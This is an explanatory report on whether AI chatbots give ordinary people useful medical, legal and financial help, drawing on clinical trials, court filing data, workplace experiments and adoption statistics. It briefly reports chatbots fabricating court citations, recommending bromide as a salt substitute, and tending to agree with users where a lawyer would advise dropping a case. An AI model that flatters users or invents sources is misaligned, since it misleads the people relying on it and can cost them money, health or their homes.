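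A later trial in the same network measured treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Penda employees co-wrote the paper, but researchers from Kenya's medical research institute and several British universities also took part.

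Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured AI, but the true effect could have been anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Notes were clearly better in the AI group, and reviewers more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. The trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly. A large benefit to patients is therefore unlikely. A small one is possible, but failures were so rare that only a much larger trial could detect it.

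The clinicians also had trouble using good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. So medical training does not remove the problem the Oxford participants had in picking out the right answer. Bean and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors using a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

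### Who asks chatbots about health, and what goes wrong

People already use AI for health advice without waiting for the trials. Surveys cited by Bean and colleagues found that one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. A more recent poll cited by Tan and colleagues found that one in four used AI tools for health advice, and about six in ten of these did so to research a condition before seeing a doctor. *CARE-Bench* reports that in a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or a condition.

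These users are not all young. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, the average age was about 50, women held 63% of the conversations, and heart conditions and diabetes were among the most common subjects. But everyone in that trial wanted to prepare for a visit to a doctor. The case for wide access is strongest for people who have no doctor to visit, and none of these polling figures separates them from people who do. Many users also have a poor grasp of medical information. In an older American survey cited in *CARE-Bench*, 36% of adults had basic or lower health literacy.

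Some patients also use chatbots to challenge the people who treat them. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, reports from workshops held in October 2026 that some patients use AI to write complaints about their care or to criticise a treatment plan. The evidence is anecdotal, but this use fits the idea of empowerment better than self-diagnosis does, because a clear letter can help a patient whether or not the chatbot can diagnose her correctly.

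Chatbots often give wrong medical answers, but documented injuries are much rarer. Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers in a test of five popular chatbots were "highly problematic". The best-known injury happened to a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. According to Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, he read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal upper limit. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but he found that they left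 out important information.

One case proves that such harm can happen, but not how often. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, describes a study in which evaluators judged only 31% of ChatGPT's answers to incomplete questions to be correct. That study did not count misdiagnoses or delays in treatment among patients. A fair estimate would also have to include people who got to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to go, and they rarely appear in case reports.

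### Advice without care

A mother who learns from a chatbot that her child may have pneumonia still needs someone to listen to the child's chest, and then needs the antibiotic. Even if expertise became free, patients like those in the second Nairobi trial would still have to pay for almost everything else. The AI in that trial cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics averaged $3.71.

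Conversation can contribute much to a diagnosis. In a 1975 study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, doctors read a referral letter and questioned the patient, and in 66 of 80 cases this led them to the diagnosis they finally accepted. The other 14 cases required more, such as an examination or a blood test. Even when a chatbot is right, its user can't order the scan that would confirm the diagnosis. Pharmacists fill prescriptions only from people authorized to write them, and surgery requires a hospital.

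Patients also need someone to answer for mistakes. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, which compared chatbots with the NHS's online symptom checker, points out that human practitioners are currently responsible for clinical decisions. Someone who acts alone on a chatbot's advice has no practitioner to hold responsible. Their medical details may also be less protected, since Flashman notes that consumer chatbots operate outside the safeguards that cover NHS records.

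*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, with 100 patients of a Boston clinic, who each talked to it before an urgent appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Independent evaluators rated its treatment plans about as appropriate and safe as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective. A physician watched each chat on a shared screen, ready to step in, and afterwards corrected any errors with the patient. None of the physicians had to stop a conversation. But every patient already belonged to the clinic, and every chat took up a doctor's time, so the study provides little evidence of how well AMIE would serve someone who has no doctor.

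## Does AI give the public useful legal and financial expertise?

Good advice could get people further in law than in medicine because they can carry out more of it themselves. In many courts they can bring or defend a case without a lawyer, but they cannot write their own prescriptions. American courts also keep public records of who sues and how the cases end, so researchers have looked for the effect of chatbots in millions of real disputes. There are no such records of how people save, borrow and invest.

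### People who face a court alone

Americans charged with a crime have a right to a lawyer, but people in civil cases such as evictions, debt claims and divorces generally do not. A 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, up from 86% five years earlier (cited in Hagan and Groff, 2024, *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap*). The United States ranks 107th of 142 countries for affordable and accessible civil justice, according to LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025). Panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 said three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

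Many of these people have a claim that is worth pursuing but too small to cover a lawyer's fees. NCSC's *GenAI Revolutionizing Court Filings* gives the example of an Arkansas homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 for a bathroom he never built. She asks a chatbot for a petition to sue him and gets a decent one that she could file after minor changes.

### Lawyers and law students with AI

AI could also reach people through the lawyers who already serve them. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 legal aid professionals paid AI tools for one to two months. A randomly chosen group also received extra support, including office hours and examples from colleagues. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*, 90% of participants said they were more productive, but only a quarter reported a medium to high increase. Every participant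 had the tools, so the study had no comparison group without them, and participants rated their own productivity.

A 25% rise in output would not close the gap. If legal aid and other services now deal adequately with 8% of poor Americans' civil legal problems, it would bring that share to 10%. Chien and Kim expect larger gains from tools that legal aid lawyers design and supervise but clients use directly.

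Randomised trials give firmer evidence about the quality of the work, though the trials below all used law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had students complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the results without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where it improved the work, the weakest students gained most.

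Schwarcz and other researchers then tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, asking 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota to do six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, and two with Vincent, which draws on a library of legal sources. The researchers randomised which tool went with which task. A co-author told the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) that even these early models gave users an advantage. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that in a later trial with about 100 students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and the students who had used it understood the underlying law no worse afterwards.

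A law student can recognise a weak argument or an irrelevant precedent, but most tenants can't. In medicine, people without training got much less out of chatbots than expected from the models' own scores. The student trials are therefore good evidence that AI can make legal help cheaper, but not that it can replace a lawyer.

### More lawsuits, few wins

For people acting alone, the best evidence comes from the American federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. The share involving people who represented themselves was about 11% for years, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, such litigants filed about 23,000 cases a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025.

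*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that self-represented cases in the 89 main federal districts rose by 62% between 2019 and 2025, while cases with lawyers fell by only 3%. AI tools therefore do not seem to have taken these cases from lawyers, and most of the new self-represented litigants would probably not have sued otherwise.

The evidence that AI is the cause is strong but circumstantial. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was almost flat before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and then rose by about three percentage points a year. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, the increase was largest in cases that rely mostly on standard documents, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases, and absent from patent and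 securities law. It also appeared in 44 states at once, which makes a local cause unlikely.

Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged one of the 800 written before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark the researchers relied on did not include legal writing and that AI detectors often wrongly flag people whose first language isn't English. The first objection is somewhat weaker because Pangram flagged almost none of the older complaints, which were legal writing too. The second could still matter if more immigrants are now suing.

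In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all the new ones asked the court to make the immigration service decide a long-delayed application. Online guides told applicants to draft the petition with Microsoft's free Copilot, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, and file in Vermont because the court there had a reputation for speed. The applicants combined AI with a template, a human check and other people's experience, which is a better method than relying on a chatbot alone.

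Cohen-Sasson found less encouraging results. He flagged complaints that read like AI writing, based on evenness of sentence length, variety of vocabulary and use of words that AI models overuse. He set the threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others (6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4), but judges dismissed more of them (61.1% against 53.6%). Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases (6.4%) and 28 of the 333 others (8.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

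AI may not have caused the extra dismissals. If a chatbot makes suing easy, people with hopeless claims will use it too, and their losses will lower the overall win rate even if the chatbot helps everyone else. Counting wins also leaves out settlements, and it may miss cases where an immigration service decides an application because the applicant sued. If twice as many people sue and the same small share win, twice as many get a judgment in their favour.

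The new plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had the filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, but the number of fee-waiver cases still rose by roughly 30% because the total number of self-represented cases grew by more than half. As far as Cohen-Sasson could tell from plaintiffs' names, first-time plaintiffs rather than habitual litigants filed 79.4% of the flagged complaints.

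Federal courts handle fewer than a tenth of American civil cases, and AI seems to be more common in the state courts that handle the rest. Stanford researchers estimated that AI helped write 72% of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, and 34% of those filed by lawyers, according to Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts*. La Gaceta's *El 38% de las demandas civiles se escribe con IA* reports that the self-represented figure was 19% in 2024. These estimates are fragile. One detector marked from 10% to 98% of the same batch as AI writing, depending on its settings, so the Stanford team estimated the overall share by comparing new complaints with ones from before ChatGPT. That method cannot identify which complaints AI helped to write.

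### What the extra cases cost

Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that as AI gives people more access to the courts, the quality of justice may fall, because claims become cheaper to bring but courts still have to deal with each one. This could happen even if the tools work well, since well-founded claims also take up judges' time.

The federal data partly support him. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented plaintiffs were generating 158% more docket entries (the filings and orders in a case) in the first 180 days than before AI. That gives courts more to read, but Shah and Levy found that cases were not taking noticeably longer, so the overload is still mostly a forecast.

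Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"* cites lawyers who said that large numbers of AI-written motions from self-represented opponents had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. It also reports that courts often order the self-represented side to pay in the end. These are anecdotes from people on the other side of such cases. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*, an article by Australian researchers, describes a documented example. A former employee of the supermarket Aldi used AI-generated arguments to claim unfair dismissal, and the tribunal ordered him to pay A$1,230 in costs because he should have realised that his claim would fail. The article adds that chatbots tend to agree with their users, whereas a lawyer sometimes has a duty to tell a client to drop the case.

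### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up decisions. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Self-represented litigants account for 885 (59%) of the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted in October 2026. Lawyers were involved in 587. In a separate database, self-represented people account for 81% of 295 Australian cases of AI misuse, which include other errors such as citing irrelevant law. These shares are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI and got right.

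The lawyers' cases show that a licence does not prevent the mistake. Some of those lawyers had used products made for their profession, such as CoCounsel and Westlaw, though in most entries the tool is unknown. Vaquill AI found that the median amount was $3,000 in entries where a lawyer was involved and the court ordered a payment.

Charlotin thinks the problem is smaller than the publicity suggests, and it may be shrinking. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better models for the decline. The recent numbers may rise as he hears of more rulings. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, worries more about unreliable arguments that cite only real cases. These are harder to expose than invented cases, because an opponent has to read and understand the cases instead of just checking that they exist.

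### Who may give legal advice

American states forbid unlicensed people and companies from practising law, which would be another problem for a software company that wanted to offer tenants a cheap AI lawyer. States generally allow anyone to publish legal information, such as an explanation of what an eviction notice is. But someone who reads a particular tenant's notice, applies the state's law to it and tells her which defence to raise is probably practising law. Tailoring a tool's answers to the user therefore makes it more useful but also more likely to break the rule.

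General chatbots give this sort of answer anyway, usually with a warning to consult a lawyer. A charity that builds a tool for tenants may run a greater legal risk because it openly promises legal help, even if its lawyers have checked the tool's answers. The rule can therefore discourage charities from building such tools, while people keep using general chatbots that are less carefully checked. A state could press a company to make its hosted chatbot refuse legal questions, but it could not withdraw an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

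Licensing protects clients. A licensed lawyer has passed examinations, owes her client loyalty and confidentiality, and can lose her right to practise. The client can also sue her for negligence. Someone who loses her home after following a chatbot's advice has none of these protections.

Licensing also protects lawyers' income by keeping out cheaper competitors. Lawyers and judges play a large part in writing and enforcing the rules, so they are deciding how much competition their profession should face. But lawyers would lose little if a chatbot advised people who could never have afforded a lawyer. They have a stronger financial motive to keep chatbots out of routine work that clients do pay for, such as simple wills and uncontested divorces.

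Less restrictive rules are possible. In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice on most matters, and the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. Chien and Kim suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets providers try a restricted service under supervision. They also suggest a voluntary seal of approval for legal aid chatbots that pass a quality check. A seal would help only if tenants recognised it and somebody kept testing the tools as the law and the models changed.

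### A tenant facing eviction

Suppose a tenant in an American city pays $1,500 a month in rent and is two months behind. Her landlord sues for three months' rent, $4,500, because he overlooked a month she paid in cash. She photographs the court papers and asks a chatbot what to do.

| Step | What the chatbot can improve | What remains outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the papers | It can explain them in plain words, or in her first language | Whether she asks in time |
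| Meeting the deadline | It can find the date and explain how to respond | The deadline, and what the court does if she misses it |
| Finding a defence | It can ask about payments, repairs and the landlord's notice | The local law, and what actually happened |
| Writing the response | It can draft the text or help her fill in the court's form | The court's fees and filing rules |
| Proving her case | It can list the evidence she needs and put it in order | Whether she kept the receipt for the cash |
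| Negotiating | It can explain an offer and suggest a reply | What the landlord and his lawyer will accept |
| Attending the hearing | It can help her practise what to say | Time off work, the other lawyer's questions and the judge's decision |

A chatbot probably helps most at the start of a case. Many tenants and debtors lose by default because they never respond or appear. Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* reports that David Engstrom, a law professor there, blames the time and cost involved, the lack of a lawyer, a confusing process and the difficulty of finding help online. A chatbot can make the process less confusing for almost nothing, but it can't provide childcare during a hearing.

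If all goes well, the tenant files on time, produces the receipt and cuts her debt to $3,000. Outside the courtroom, the landlord's lawyer offers to forgive the debt if she leaves within 30 days, and she has ten minutes to decide. The chatbot can explain the offer, but a local lawyer would know whether this judge usually gives tenants longer and whether the city has emergency money for rent. Even in New York City, where a local law promises poorer tenants a free lawyer, many face eviction without one.

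Landlords, like tenants, can use chatbots, and if that makes their paperwork cheaper, they may sue after one missed payment instead of two. So far, almost all the growth in self-representation in federal courts has come from people who sue, whereas tenants and debtors mostly need help defending themselves.

### Money

None of the court evidence shows whether chatbots help people save, borrow or invest. A fair test would compare the debts, fees and savings of households with and without a chatbot after a year or more. The Kenyan trial of AI business advice comes closer to this than any exam score, but running a small business is different from managing a household's money.

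Some financial questions have answers that anyone can check. A woman with $3,000 in savings at 4% and $3,000 of credit-card debt at 24% loses about $600 a year by keeping both. A chatbot that tells her to pay off the card with her savings has the arithmetic right. The advice may still be bad if she is about to lose her job and the card company could cut her credit limit, because she would then have no money for rent. A good adviser asks about this before answering. A chatbot can ask too, but if it doesn't, she has to know to mention her job, much as the patients in the Oxford trial had to know which symptoms to mention.

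Investment advice is harder to grade because one year's return is a poor measure of its quality. A sensible, varied set of investments can lose money in a bad year, while a reckless bet on one company can double. A better test would check whether the recommended investments have low fees, are spread across many companies and are suited to when the person will need the money.

Users would find it hard to tell if a chatbot was biased towards particular products. It might favour a fund because the fund's name appears often in its training text, or because the company running the chatbot earns referral fees. An investment of $50,000 that grows at 5% a year becomes about $216,000 after 30 years, but only about $162,000 if the fund charges one percentage point more each year. Researchers can test for this bias by describing the same customer many times, changing only the names of the funds on offer,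 and checking whether the chatbot still picks the cheaper one.

Human advisers have conflicts of interest too, and the law tries to limit them. A registered investment adviser in the United States has a fiduciary duty to put clients' interests first and disclose any conflicts. Brokers work under a different standard. In Britain, a firm generally needs authorisation to recommend a particular investment to a particular person, and customers can complain to an independent ombudsman. A company that offers a general chatbot may owe its users no comparable duty, and it usually tells them in its terms of use not to treat the answers as professional advice.

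These protections apply only to people who have an adviser, and many advisers don't take clients with small savings. For someone with $2,000 and a credit card, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a relative, a website or a bank employee with products to sell. Advice on debts and fees could help her even if the chatbot were useless for choosing shares.

### Who notices the mistake, and who pays

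In court, an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The landlord's lawyer can look up a suspicious case in minutes, and a missed deadline soon leads to a judgment. But if the chatbot never mentions that the landlord gave the wrong kind of notice, his lawyer will not bring it up, and the tenant may never learn that she had a defence. She can lose her home or be ordered to pay costs because of such mistakes, while the landlord may pay his lawyer to answer bad arguments and taxpayers pay for the judge's time.

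Some financial errors also show up quickly, as when a wrong tax return brings a penalty or a borrower can't afford a loan repayment. But no opponent checks a saver's decisions. If she follows a chatbot into an expensive fund, her balance may still rise every year, and she may discover the $54,000 difference only when she retires, if ever. By then she may no longer have the chatbot's answer, and she bears the whole loss unless she can show that somebody owed her a duty.

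## Does equal access make people more equal?

A chatbot helps a tenant who faces eviction, but her landlord can use one too. Whether she becomes more likely to win depends on how much each of them gains. In a simple model of a contest, each side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates from real disputes.

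| What AI does | Weaker side's strength | Stronger side's strength | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Adds 3 to each side | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| Triples both sides | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Triples the weaker side and multiplies the stronger by six | 3 | 24 | 11% |

AI acts like an addition when its help doesn't depend on what the user already has, and like a multiplication when it makes existing resources go further. In the second case, a firm with four good lawyers gets four times as much extra work from AI as a firm with one. The last row shows what could happen if the richer side also buys more AI. Equal additions raise the weaker side's chance, but never above 50%, however large they are.

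When AI triples both sides' strength, neither is more likely to win than before, though both may have paid for it. The model only fits contests where one person's success is another's failure, such as lawsuits, job applications and haggling over a price. Someone who uses a chatbot to learn a language or repair a boiler can succeed without anyone else doing worse. Equal access can therefore make everyone better off without changing who is ahead.

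### Who gains most at work

Early workplace studies suggested that equal access to AI could narrow gaps in performance. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, who each did two writing tasks typical of their jobs. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task. ChatGPT cut the time people took by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and the gap between weak and strong writers narrowed.

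Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more. The best agents got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

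Later studies found the same pattern in other groups. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average and less experienced developers gained more. In the paper's own randomised experiment, AI raised productivity more among people with less education. In a follow-up exercise that everyone did without AI, the less educated participants who had used AI earlier did slightly better than those who hadn't, so using it had not made them worse at working alone, at least in the short run.

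Even gains like these would only slightly change a lopsided contest. If the weaker side in the illustration became 30% stronger and the stronger side gained nothing, the weaker side's chance of winning would rise from 20% to about 25%.

An experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a GPT-4-based business assistant to a random selection of 640 small-business owners and followed the whole group for five months. The assistant had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Applied to the two sides in the illustration, these changes would lower the weaker side's chance from 20% to about 17%.

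Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked the assistant similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. The patients in the Oxford medical trial had similar trouble picking the right diagnosis from a chatbot's suggestions. A support agent can usually tell within minutes whether a suggested reply has solved the customer's problem, but a shopkeeper who follows the assistant's advice to cut prices, advertise or change suppliers may not know for months whether she chose well.

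The wider research fits this explanation. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, concluded that AI helps most consistently with structured tasks, and that results on ambiguous tasks vary with the user's skill and strategy. It found that weaker performers often gained most, but the effects on inequality were mixed. In the simplest experiments, many participants just pasted in the AI's answer. That narrows the gap in their output, but it also makes it less clear why an employer would need a worker to do this.

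In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) looked at which skills still matter when everyone has AI. They randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model improved performance on average. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. The participants who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the model and checking them, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Giving people a conceptual map of the subject reduced the spread of results, so some of this inequality may be easy to fix.

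The other study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Counting only successes with firm evidence, such as a program passing its tests, people in software jobs succeeded in 34% of sessions that produced code, and people in other jobs in 29%. Understanding the problem made a larger difference. Users who seemed to be novices at the task succeeded in 15% of all their sessions, and those with at least intermediate knowledge in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others.

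In this study, an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules the program must enforce. Claude Code does most of the programming, which makes her almost the equal of a programmer. She still has to bring the accounting knowledge herself, and someone without it gets much less from the same tool. However, the study was not an experiment, and Claude itself rated both the users' expertise and their success.

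### Beginners who never get the job

A tool that makes beginners better at a job doesn't guarantee that anyone will hire them. If an assistant lets a new support agent work like an experienced one, her employer might hire more beginners, or it might need fewer agents altogether. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using American payroll records, that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older people in the same jobs had held steady or grown. The timing points to AI, but payroll records can't show why a company didn't hire someone, and other economic changes may have contributed.

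The two findings by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are compatible because the support-agent study covered people who already had jobs. AI can narrow the gap between new and experienced staff even as the number of new staff shrinks.

In a survey of Claude users by Anthropic (2026), people early in their careers were the most concerned about losing their jobs. They also gave higher estimates than other respondents of how much of their work AI could do. Anthropic linked about 9,700 replies to records of how respondents used Claude, and those who delegated most to it were the most optimistic about their own prospects. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so the survey doesn't represent young people in general.

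### When the agents do the bargaining

People compete directly through AI when their agents negotiate with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then haggled without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged real goods to carry out the deals from one all-Opus run, and they didn't know which models had represented them.

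People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The employees with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice, and rated its deals as fair as those made by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. People who can't tell that their agent bargains badly have no reason to look for a better one.

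Instructions made much less difference than the model. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. If this holds elsewhere, giving everyone the same agent could put a shy person on equal terms with a skilled haggler, a larger equalising effect than any in the table. If people had different agents, the result would depend on who had paid for the better one. However, the experiment was small, and its participants were colleagues trading household items for low stakes. Anthropic also sells both models and charges more for the one that got better deals.

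An earlier simulation, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Sellers with a weaker agent earned 9.5% less than sellers whose agent was as strong as the buyer's, and buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more. The goods and customers were invented and the weakest models were already old, so the effect may be a different size in real shops.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposed remedies, which are to give everybody a decent basic agent and to certify how capable agents are, so that people can choose to deal only with agents of similar ability. Certification could work in a market with many sellers, but it wouldn't help a tenant whose landlord has a better agent if she can't rent from anyone else. The paper also argues that agents could reduce a different inequality, the power that online platforms have over their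 users. For example, an agent that compared prices across ten shopping sites would make its owner less dependent on how any one site ranks its products.

### Who uses AI

These comparisons assume that both sides use AI at all. Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in a given period and compares the "Global North" (broadly, the richer countries) with the "Global South".

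| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The 2025 figures come from a January report by Microsoft (2026), the next ones from Microsoft (2026) in May, and the latest from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses, but the ratio has hardly changed, so use has grown by a similar proportion in both groups. This resembles the row of the first table in which AI triples both sides.

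Microsoft sells AI products and bases these estimates on data from its own software, which it adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of weak coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, Microsoft also doesn't yet count every new AI service and expects China's figure in particular to rise when it counts more. Since China is usually considered part of the Global South, the real gap may be smaller than estimated. But the measure counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as someone who runs agents all day, so it could miss a much larger gap in how much people use AI.

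Income is part of the explanation. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft paper that introduced the measure, found a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its economic output. But the United States, where many of the leading models come from, ranked 21st in early 2026, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

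People also need electricity, an internet connection and a model that works well in their language. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for models to learn from, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. Better models can help. Microsoft partly credits better performance in Asian languages for faster adoption in Asia, where South Korea, Thailand and Japan gained most in early 2026. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt small, cheap models to local languages and needs instead of trying to build frontier models. Published weights make that easier because local developers can retrain an existing model.

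Anthropic's data show that use of Claude per working-age person varies widely between countries. In June 2026 Australia used Claude 6.4 times as much as its share of the working-age population would predict, Brazil 0.96 times and Haiti 0.14 times, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Use per working-age person was therefore about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti. In data from 2025, Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher output per person used Claude about 0.7% more, so one twice as rich would use it about 60% more. Claude is only one product and is especially popular with programmers, so these figures are weak evidence of who uses a free chatbot to ask about a rash.

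Use of Claude is becoming more equal within the United States but not between countries. Anthropic (2026) found that, after adjusting for population, the ten American states with the highest use accounted for 38% of the total in February 2026, down from 40% three months earlier. The share of the top 20 countries rose from 45% to 48% over the same period. Convergence between the states has slowed, and Anthropic now expects them to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, instead of the two to five it had predicted.

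Neither company's figures show individual users' income or education. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, about half of American adults with a bachelor's degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Many more people have started using AI since then, so the gap may have changed.

People who start late could be at a disadvantage if users get better with practice. In Anthropic's data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for task, model and country. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got poor results may also have left within six months, and the first to sign up may have been more skilled to begin with.

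### Cheaper answers and bigger budgets

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, estimated that the cheapest model as good as GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. A person who couldn't afford a useful model one year can often get an equally good one almost free a year or two later. In the contest, this is like adding the same amount to both sides.

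But the best systems cost more, and many do better when they work on a problem for longer. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month subscription, ten times the price of its ordinary one, with a mode that used more computing power on hard questions. An organisation with money can also run many agents at once and keep the best result.

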